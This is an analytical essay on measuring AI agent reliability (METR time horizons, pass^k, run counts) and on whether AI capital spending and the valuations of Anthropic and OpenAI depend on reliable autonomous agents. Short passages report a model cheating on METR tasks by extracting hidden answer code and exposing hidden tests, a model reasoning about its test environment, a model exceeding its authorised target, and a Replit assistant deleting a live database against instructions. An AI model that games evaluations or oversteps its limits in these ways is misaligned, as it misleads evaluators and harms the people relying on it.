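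Real agents seem to fail in both ways. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The measured ratios are also very uncertain. METR fits its curve on the assumption that a capable model almost never fails a very short task, so a few careless failures on such tasks can flatten the whole curve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The ratio rose from roughly 0.1 to more than 0.2, although the results on longer tasks were the same. That increase is as large as the difference between the ratio for Opus 4.5 and the upper limit for Mythos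 Preview.

Errors in the task lengths probably lower the ratio too. Only five of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have times from real people (METR, 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*). The rest are estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that about a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. METR also checked which kind of curve best predicted results on held-out groups of tasks. The best one gave every model the same steepness, and therefore the same ratio. That analysis predates Mythos Preview, but it makes noise a likely explanation for the apparent improvement.

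Even a precise ratio would be a poor test of self-correction on its own. If an agent started to repair nine-tenths of its errors on every kind of task, both horizons would grow tenfold and the ratio would not change. With the Weibull curve that Ord discusses, the ratio is 0.32^(1/k), or about 0.15 for agents and only 0.05 for people. The ratio would also rise if a model got worse at long tasks, because its 50% horizon would fall towards its 80% horizon.

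The 80% horizon itself is more informative. Todd's test was whether Mythos Preview would reach an 80% horizon of about six hours. METR's figure is about half that, but still about three times the figure for Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At a doubling time of four and a half months, tripling should take about seven months, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of that trend, much as it was on AECI.

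On METR's tasks, a break would mean an 80% time horizon four times as long as the trend predicts, reached nine months earlier than expected, with the next few models staying that far above the trend. Reaching a fixed target such as eight hours wouldn't be enough, because the ordinary trend from Opus 4.6 would get there by about spring 2027. A smaller gain would be enough on OpenAI's research tasks, where the implied 80% horizon barely moved between March and October. Reaching two hours on those tasks within a year would be a clear departure.

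### Succeeding every time

A firm that hands over the same kind of job every week needs the agent to get it right every week. In 2024 Yao and colleagues released τ-bench (tau-bench), a simulation of customer service, and scored agents by pass^k, the chance of completing a task on all of k tries. The more common pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If an agent has an 80% chance on every task, then

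pass@5 = 1 − 0.2^5 = 99.97%

pass^5 = 0.8^5 = 33%

GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single try and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks on all eight tries.

Repeated tries also help distinguish bad luck from a lack of skill. An agent that always completes four tasks in five and never completes the fifth has the same 80% average as one with an 80% chance of completing each task. But its pass^5, the share of tasks completed on all five tries, is 80% rather than 33%. The first agent is much more useful, because a firm can learn which tasks not to give it.

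The most thorough recent work of this kind is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 26 tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and introduced tool faults with a probability of 20%.

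Over those 24 months, accuracy improved much more than the researchers' overall reliability score, which rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would be right. On GAIA, however, they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, which a firm needs to know if it wants to check only the doubtful ones.

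Rabanser and colleagues describe this as an industry-wide plateau in reliability. Part of it may come from the way they measure consistency. Each task gets a score of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of tries that succeed. An agent that always fails a task scores 1. If its successor succeeds half the time, the score drops to 0, and it gets back to 1 only when the agent succeeds every time. Progress on hard tasks can therefore make a model look less consistent, whereas pass^k can't fall when success rates rise. The overall score also rewards agents for taking similar steps and using similar amounts of compute each time. An auditor may care about that, but it has little to do with whether the accounts are right.

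The study used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, so it can't establish a plateau across all kinds of work. But it is good evidence that higher accuracy has not brought dependable behaviour. A pass^8 above 90% on unfamiliar tasks would be a clear change. If the tasks were all equally hard, the agent would need to succeed on about 98.7% of single tries to reach that level. If it always completed some tasks and never completed others, a 90% success rate would be enough, but the firm could then rely on it for the tasks it completes.

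### Planted errors and longer jobs

Testers can check directly whether an agent repairs mistakes by planting one in a long job without any hint that it is there. They might change a formula in a workbook that the agent saved an hour earlier, then see whether the agent notices, restores the formula and redoes everything that relied on it. Half of the workbooks should have no planted mistake, so that testers can count false alarms. The broken tools in the Princeton study can't replace this test, because a broken tool usually returns an error message, which alerts the agent to the problem.

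The testers would also need to see the whole run, not just the finished forecast, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends for tests of agents in general.

A high repair rate would still need a second check with natural errors. Wu and colleagues found that small models trained on planted errors often missed their own. Leading models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and observed it reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that expects planted errors may search a workbook far more carefully than it would in ordinary use.

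Task length is another clue, because the success rate of an agent that repairs nearly all its errors should fall very little as tasks get longer. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. The half-life rule predicted 21% on tasks twice as long, but the agents achieved 35%. But they had also beaten the rule's prediction in March, when they succeeded on 13% of the longer tasks instead of the predicted 5%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would explain both results without any repair.

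A break would be easier to recognise at high success rates. If agents completed 90% of four-hour jobs, a constant hazard would predict 81% for eight-hour jobs of the same kind, so 88% or more would suggest a break. The jobs have to be genuinely long, though. METR points out that 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could share them.

### Human help and office work

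OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. If that share was the same in October, when 35% of such tasks succeeded, the agents completed fewer than 18% successfully without help.

How often staff intervene is probably the most useful measure for an employer, because interventions take up the labour that agents are supposed to save. It is easy to misread, though, because staff may also intervene less if they have grown used to trusting the agent, give it easier jobs or write better instructions. A company could guard against this by keeping the mix of jobs fixed and having experts check a random sample of finished work without knowing whether anyone had intervened.

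The checks also need to record how severe the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. An agent that needs help on only one job in a hundred may still be unusable if its failures are that severe.

Wider use of AI is weaker evidence of a break than a drop in human interventions. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread quickly despite being unreliable, because programmers review the output before it takes effect.

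AI research is an unusual kind of office work, so a general break should also show up in other office work. The signs so far are not encouraging. In late November 2026 Kahn reported that many models remained poor at basic office tasks. On τ-bench, where agents change bookings and issue refunds, the newest models in the Princeton study broke fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Both findings concern released models, and unreleased ones may be better. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as the world's best model at using a computer, but the best model could still make too many mistakes to work alone.

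Office work is also messier than most tests. Second Thoughts reports that METR rated the messiness of its original tasks at 3.2 out of 16 on average, with none above 8, while writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15. METR has since found that agents do substantially worse when their work is marked as a whole than when a program marks it. A good office test would use real requests with missing information and conflicting instructions, and let the client decide whether the result is acceptable.

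### How many runs does a claim need?

A few dozen successes in a row can't establish very high reliability. An agent with a true success rate of 99% completes n independent tasks without a failure with probability 0.99^n. That probability drops below 5% at n = 299, so a tester needs 299 runs without a failure to claim at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence. If one run fails, the total needed rises to 473.

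| Reliability claimed (95% confidence) | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

An agent that barely meets the required success rate will almost always fail the test. Even an agent with a true success rate of 99.9% has only a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve the problem. If an agent completes 30 tasks ten times each without a failure, the 300 successes are good evidence about those 30 tasks. But if the agent always fails some other kinds of task, the tester has only 30 useful samples, enough to support a claim of about 90% reliability. METR's collection has about 230 tasks, many of them short. Timing one person on each of 299 eight-hour tasks would take 2,392 hours, more than a working year.

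Faulty tasks make matters worse, because if one task in 50 has a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent scores 98%. Researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton group used only the other 26. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more tasks and because broken ones would distort the results. Claims of 99% reliability on day-long work will therefore probably have to come from firms that already have thousands of similar jobs and know what a good result looks like.

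### Cheating on the test

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much one scoring decision can matter. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways.

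| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If horizons had doubled every four and a half months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, they would have reached about 25 hours by late June. The same runs therefore put Sol about five months behind that trend or more than 15 months ahead of it, depending on which figure is used. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

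Counting cheating as failure is sensible, but it can later create a false jump in measured ability. Sol might have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. A successor with the same ability that cheated less would then get a much longer horizon. OpenAI says that Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one internal test and that GPT-6 Astra never did. If that difference carries over to METR's tasks, part of any increase in Astra's horizon could come from better behaviour rather than better self-correction.

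### Changing the software around the model

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. The other uses features designed by the model's developer to also keep the model's hidden reasoning and compress long histories. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none".

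Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same comparison. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement in a short time. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July that keeping Sol's reasoning and compressing its history could triple its scores without changing the model.

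Customers buy the model and its software harness together, so the higher score is a legitimate measure of the product. But testing whether scaling produced a break requires running the old and new models in the same harness, ideally in both the old harness and the new one.

There was also a more direct sign of self-checking in a third harness, which let Astra run its own code. The model wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened in a game, which is close to the behaviour the forecasters have in mind. However, the games follow fixed rules and show the result of every move, so a wrong prediction becomes obvious almost immediately. ARC Prize itself says the benchmark doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

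### Best attempts and staff estimates

Developers sometimes report whether a model succeeded in any of several attempts. The programmer Simon Willison lists Astra as scoring 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. If the attempts were independent, Astra's success rate could be as low as 70% on a single try and 24% on all four, though the true rates could be much higher. Taking the best of four is reasonable when a program can identify the successful attempt, but not when a client receives only one set of accounts.

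Staff reports of their own productivity are even weaker evidence. METR gave little weight to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported in October. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR had already concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

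People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026, but there is no obvious reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed. Randomly assigning some tasks to be done without AI, as that trial did, is a much better way to measure the effect than a poll.

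### Which results would be convincing?

In the most convincing case, an independent organisation would test at least two successive models on unseen tasks, in the same harness and with the same rules on cheating. Both models would have 80% horizons at least four times as long as the earlier trend predicted, and would complete most tasks on all eight tries. Outside AI research, several firms would find that fewer than 5% of successful day-long jobs had needed human help, and their audits would find no increase in serious errors.

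Those results would establish a break in reliability but not its cause. To credit self-correction, experts would also have to read the records of the runs and find that the models were correcting a much larger share of their own natural errors. The cause might not matter to an employer, but it matters for forecasting, because a model that makes fewer mistakes on familiar work may still be unable to recover from mistakes on unfamiliar work.

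Some results should count strongly against a break. One is another year in which benchmark scores and 50% horizons keep rising while the 80% horizon on companies' own work stays below half an hour and people still have to help with about half of the successful long tasks. Another is a jump that disappears when testers exclude cheating or use the old harness. A third is one impressive model whose successors fall back to the old trend. Steady improvement on every measure at the existing pace would not be a break, although after a few years it could make agents as useful as a break would.

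## What do current AI investments assume?

Current AI investments assume several more years of very fast sales growth. Growth in today's uses, mainly coding tools and assistants, could plausibly pay for the equipment that the largest cloud companies bought in 2026. Justifying those companies' plans for 2027 and the current valuations of the leading AI developers probably also requires agents that can do whole jobs without a person checking the result.

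### What the companies are buying

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how their forecasts have changed.

| Company | Forecast for 2026 in January | Forecast for 2026 in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
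| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |

The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft trimmed its forecast by $5 billion in October but blamed late deliveries by suppliers. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

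Companies and analysts expect spending to rise in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion. Bank of America forecasts $1.16 trillion for the large cloud companies, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), and Goldman Sachs forecasts about $1.2 trillion for the five largest.

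The equipment's lifespan matters almost as much as its cost. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. A building that stands half empty until 2029 may still pay for itself in the 2030s, but a chip that sits idle from 2026 until 2029 will have lost about half of its six-year life.

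### Where the money comes from

Until recently, the four companies could easily pay for this out of their profits. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $144 billion more cash than they spent on property and equipment. In the same months of 2026, that surplus fell to $1.3 billion, according to the Turkish market report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta also stopped buying back their own shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025.

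So the companies have to raise more of the money from lenders and investors. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta is considering $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Oracle, a smaller company that builds data centres for OpenAI and others, plans to raise about $40 billion in debt and shares, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). The exact share of investment funded by debt is hard to calculate because companies pool borrowed money with their other cash.

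Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. The same five have promised to spend more than $3 trillion in future years, $1.3 trillion on leases and $1.9 trillion on other purchases, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Some of that, such as content licences, has nothing to do with AI. But Google's share, over $1 trillion, is about eight times what it was a year earlier, and some of Meta's data centre leases run up to 30 years. If demand falls short, a company can cancel next year's chip order much more easily than a lease it has already signed.

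### Circular deals

Some of the demand for chips and data centres comes from AI developers that are spending their suppliers' money. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on cloud computing. The cloud company then spends $6 billion of that on the chipmaker's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales and the chipmaker reports $6 billion, although no customer outside these three companies has paid for anything yet.

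Some of Anthropic's suppliers also help finance it. Amazon owns nearly 15% of its outstanding shares and Google about 13%, according to Mint, and both sell it computing. When Anthropic went public in November, it sold another $26 billion of shares privately to a group that included Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom, another chip company, guarantees $29 billion. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are also backing Meta's planned $95 billion issue, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

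Circular deals are not necessarily a bad idea. Suppliers have long lent money to promising customers, and Anthropic's revenue shows that many other people want its product. But these deals make it harder to tell how much demand would survive if investors stopped supplying cash. They also concentrate risk, since a chipmaker that has invested in its customer loses both a sale and an investment if the customer fails.

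### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, is the best evidence so far on whether an AI developer can make money. Revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter.

Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion in a month. Four times its third-quarter revenue is only $68 billion. The difference is to be expected when a company is growing this quickly, but Anthropic has not yet had $81 billion in revenue in a year. About four-fifths of this year's growth came from customers who pay by usage and can cut back at any time.

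Anthropic's operations roughly break even. The company had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when computing costs grew faster than revenue. It prefers an adjusted figure that leaves out some costs. By that measure it made $1.6 billion in the first half, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), while by the standard measure it lost $693 million.

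The reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months is misleading. According to Anews (2026), $94.3 billion of it came from changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion in return for the right to 1% of its shares, when the company is worth $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, the note is worth $3 billion. Under accounting rules, the company must record the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid nothing and its business is doing well.

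Existing shareholders bear the cost of the notes because they end up owning a smaller part of the company. A valuation of Anthropic that counts all the new shares already includes this cost, so subtracting the accounting loss as well would count it twice. Of the remaining $9.7 billion, only about $1.3 billion was operating loss.

The cash figures support much the same conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that by the end of June Anthropic had raised a total of $141 billion and still held about $132 billion. He considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most. That was a fair reading of the second quarter, but the third quarter makes it less certain.

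### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's biggest risk lies in the future, and its accounts contain little information about it. The company has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, 11 times its run rate. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) lists some of the contracts, including $114.5 billion with Google Cloud until 2033, $110 billion with Amazon until 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX. Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity even if it doesn't use it.

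About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due within 12 months. (The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), reporting on a September draft, described $518 billion as spending planned for the coming year, but that was almost certainly a total for many years.) If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, these payments would leave only $11 billion for staff and everything else. If the run rate instead kept rising by $10 billion a month, Anthropic would take in about $140 billion over the year, and the payments would take half of it. Anthropic can therefore afford the commitments if growth continues, but they would become dangerous if it stopped.

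Customers have promised much less in return. Anthropic warned in its September draft that many of its largest clients had no long-term contract and could leave. One of them, Meta, has been looking to use Anthropic's models less as it develops its own. The firms building Anthropic's capacity rely on borrowed money. If lenders pull back, some of that capacity may never be built, which would be unwelcome but might give Anthropic some protection if customers leave.

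### What investors paid

Press reports of Anthropic's value in November ranged from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion, partly because the share price moved and partly because some figures were based on outstanding shares, which already exist, and others on a fully diluted count. A fully diluted count adds shares the company will probably have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options.

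| | Share price | Value of outstanding shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November 2026 | $83 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| First-day close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Close on 4 December | $126 | $1.66 trillion | About $2.3 trillion |

The first-day values come from The Paypers (2026), and the December price and the $1.66 trillion figure come from *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German report for private investors. The last fully diluted value is calculated from the share counts implied by the earlier rows. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the price had been as low as $73.85 on 25 November, so investors are far from sure what the company is worth.

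A fully diluted value of $2.3 trillion is about 28 times the run rate. For a buyer who wants a 10% annual return and sells at the end of 2030, the company would have to be worth about $3.4 trillion by then. If investors in 2030 pay 25 times annual profit, the company must earn about $135 billion a year. If it keeps 20% of its sales as profit, it needs revenue of about $670 billion, which is eight times the present run rate and requires growth of roughly 70% a year for four years.

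Professional estimates are similar. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, found that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion at the time required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40–50%. Gross margin is the share of sales left after the direct cost of serving customers, and PitchBook put Anthropic's at about 44% in the second quarter. The valuation is now about 2.4 times as high. If the required revenue rose in proportion, it would be roughly $800 billion to $1.1 trillion. PitchBook also estimated that a gross margin below 35% would reduce the company's fair value by at least 70%.

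### OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI publishes no full accounts, and reports of its revenue conflict. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. In October, according to a Reuters source quoted by The Paypers, OpenAI told investors that the figure was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by year-end. The Axios sources may have been quoting the projection or measuring something else.

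The lower number now looks right. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that the company had ended the third quarter with close to $50 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's outlook. People familiar with the matter blamed the shortfall largely on the weak reception of the company's newest model, GPT-6.2.

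The $50 billion figure combines revenue from active subscriptions with recent usage projected over a year, so one unusually busy or quiet month can change it.

OpenAI has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly, that is more than $180 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue. It is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. The lower valuation is 25 times revenue, nearly as high a multiple as Anthropic's, although OpenAI's revenue has been flat for two months. Two months is a short time, and OpenAI has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, but investors at this price are counting on growth to resume.

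### A break-even calculation

To estimate how much customers would have to pay to make the 2026 spending worthwhile, we can start with $730 billion, the middle of the four companies' forecasts. Some of that would have gone on ordinary cloud servers anyway. An investor's article in The Business Times, *The trillion-dollar question behind the AI trade*, assumes that three-quarters goes to AI, which gives about $550 billion.

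Now suppose that the companies want a return of 10% a year on this money. The equal yearly payment that recovers an investment K over n years, with a return of r, is

yearly payment = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

If the rest of the industry divides its spending as Google does, about $358 billion of the $550 billion goes to servers, which last six years and have to bring in $82 billion a year. The other $192 billion goes to buildings and power equipment, which have to bring in $23 billion a year over a 20-year life. Together, they have to bring in about $105 billion a year.

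Customers must pay more than this, because running a data centre also takes electricity, staff and salespeople. At Amazon's cloud business, by the same investor's figures, these other costs are about twice depreciation (the yearly loss in the equipment's value), and operating profit before the AI boom was about 30% of sales. That leaves roughly half of each dollar of sales for equipment and profit. The 2026 purchases therefore need about $210 billion of revenue a year for six years, though this estimate is sensitive to the assumptions.

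| Assumptions | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| Servers last six years, 10% return, half of sales left for equipment and profit | $210 billion |
| Required return is 15% | $250 billion |
| Only 35% of sales left | $300 billion |
| Servers last three years | $330 billion |
| All three changes together | $535 billion |

(The table ignores tax and assumes that every server is busy from the first day, so the true requirement is probably somewhat higher.)

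OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion. They can't pay all of it to the cloud companies, because they also have to pay their own staff, and revenue also has to cover older data centres. The figure excludes what Google and Microsoft earn from their own AI products, and whatever Meta gains from better-targeted advertising. Adding the cloud companies' total sales would count some revenue twice, because much of what the two developers earn from customers goes straight to the cloud companies. Present revenue probably falls short of what one year's purchases require, but a year or two of growth at the recent rate could make up the difference.

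The revenue AI needs rises if the spending continues. If the companies spent as much every year as in 2026, six generations of servers would be running at once by the early 2030s, and AI would need about $1.3 trillion of revenue a year. If they spent $1 trillion every year, the amount forecasters expect for 2027, it would need about $1.7 trillion.

### Other estimates, and who made them

The Business Times investor's assumptions require much more revenue. He assumes AI spending of $750 billion a year, all written off over six years. By the early 2030s, that means $750 billion of depreciation and $1.5 trillion of other costs each year. With an operating margin of 25%, annual revenue would have to be $3 trillion.

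Most of the difference between $1.7 trillion and $3 trillion comes from the profit required. A 25% margin on $3 trillion of revenue is $750 billion a year, or about a third of the equipment's average book value. AI would need that return to be almost as profitable as cloud computing used to be. A 10% return is closer to the minimum lenders and shareholders would accept. The two figures give a reasonable range for the revenue the 2027 plans need if they continue.

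Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that his company alone will need $1 trillion of annual revenue within a few years to keep ahead of its spending, according to The Business Times' *The trillion-dollar question hanging over AI*. This fits what the share price implies, but he has an interest in persuading people that such revenue is possible. Goldman Sachs, which earned money from the success of Anthropic's share sale as a lead underwriter, still doesn't expect the company to have a full year of positive free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) until 2030.

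In 2023, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated that one year of spending on AI chips required $200 billion of revenue, and that revenue was at least $125 billion a year short (Buteau, *Lessons from David Cahn*). OpenAI and Anthropic have since brought in enough revenue to fill a gap of that size. But the four largest companies' capital spending has nearly tripled since 2024, so the revenue needed has kept rising.

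Cahn's interests are mixed. Liu's *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence* describes his firm, Sequoia, as a major investor in OpenAI, and early in 2026 Sequoia declared that AGI (artificial general intelligence) had already arrived. Cahn's doubts about the spending are more credible because they are awkward for such an investor. But Sequoia mostly backs companies that rent computing power, which would benefit if others built too much of it.

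### Does the spending need AGI?

Cahn titled a post *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, a reference to the god who arrives at the end of a play to rescue characters from a hopeless situation. On the Big Technology Podcast, Cahn also discussed the pursuit of AGI as the reason companies keep spending. The title probably means that only AGI would justify the spending they now plan.

Sequoia's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* gives a good explanation of why companies might overspend on AI even if they are right about the technology. It imagines the only AI company in the world, which knows that AI will matter as much as the internet. That company would build slowly, wait for revenue and improve its designs as it went. Real companies build quickly because they fear that a rival will build first. The data centres could therefore be a poor investment for the people who paid for them, even if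 AI changes the world.

Current sales are the first argument against Cahn. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it was in the same period a year earlier. It had 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter. Revenue would have to grow by a little under 60% a year to get from $131 billion to $1.3 trillion in five years, and it has been growing far faster than that.

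In dollars, though, that means adding an average of about $234 billion every year. Anthropic's gain in October was equivalent to $120 billion a year and OpenAI's was about zero, so together they were growing at roughly half the necessary pace. Google, Microsoft, Meta and others would have to supply the rest, and some of their AI sales replace existing sales. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% to 12% between the first and third quarters, partly because people were reading AI summaries instead of clicking on links. Anthropic and OpenAI have also cut prices on some models. In a Capgemini survey, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

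It is also unclear how fast ordinary firms will buy AI. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told NPR that radios went from about 10% to 90% of American homes within a decade, while washing machines took several. Servers that last six years could still be in use when demand arrives if firms buy AI as quickly as households bought radios, but not if they take as long as households did with washing machines.

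AGI may nonetheless be unnecessary, as one reader's reply to Cahn illustrates. If AI cut a $55 trillion wage bill by 1% and raised productivity across a $110 trillion world economy by 3%, the gain would be nearly $4 trillion a year. The two gains overlap, and the firms using AI would keep most of the total, but if AI sellers kept a third, they would receive about $1.3 trillion. That would cover spending at the 2026 rate but not at the 2027 rate. Assistants and coding tools could conceivably produce a gain of this size without doing anyone's whole job, though the AI100 panel's verdict on returns suggests they haven't yet.

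Current share prices require more. An assistant is worth at most the value of the time it saves. If an accountant costs $100,000 a year and an assistant makes her 20% more productive, her firm should pay at most about $20,000 a year for it, and less if she spends some of the saved time checking its work. At $10,000 per user, Anthropic would need 67 million such users to reach $670 billion, and its rivals would have to find other customers. Anthropic could charge a much larger share of the accountant's salary for an agent that kept a client's books unsupervised, so it would need far fewer customers. Such an agent wouldn't have to be AGI, since it could be useless at most other jobs, but it would have to be far more reliable than the agents in OpenAI's own records.

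Anthropic seems to be counting on an even more ambitious advance, models that improve their successors. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, this is the core of its business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

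## How would reliable autonomous reasoning change what those investments are worth?

Agents that worked reliably without supervision would be far more valuable to the firms that use them, but today's AI investors would receive only part of the gain. Competition could pass most of it on to customers. Faster economic growth would probably also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today. AI's success could also cause some lenders to data centres to lose money.

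### The cost of an accepted task

Suppose an agent's attempt at a task costs $2 and a person's time to check it costs $30. (The figures in this example are invented.) If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the firm sends every failure back for another attempt, each accepted task costs an average of $32 / 0.8 = $40, of which $37.50 pays for checking.

If the success rate rises to 99% and the firm checks only one result in 20, an attempt and its share of the checking cost about $3.50. But 1% of the results are wrong, and the firm doesn't check 95% of those, so it also has to allow for unnoticed failures. If each one costs $1,000, they add about $9.50 to the average cost of a task, for a total of about $13. If each one costs $10,000, they add $95, and the firm would do better to keep checking everything, at about $32 a task.

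In general,

cost per accepted task = (a + q × h + (1 − q) × (1 − p) × L) / (1 − q × (1 − p))

where a is the price of an attempt, h the cost of a check, q the share of results the firm checks, p the agent's success rate and L the cost of an unnoticed failure. The formula assumes that checks never miss anything. On that assumption, the cheapest policy is always to check everything or nothing, though a real firm would keep some spot checks in case the agent got worse. The table gives the cost per task under the cheaper of the two policies.

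| Success rate | Unnoticed failure costs $100 | Unnoticed failure costs $1,000 | Unnoticed failure costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $22 (no checks) | $40 (check all) | $40 (check all) |
| 99% | $3 (no checks) | $12 (no checks) | $32 (check all) |
| 99.9% | $2 (no checks) | $3 (no checks) | $12 (no checks) |

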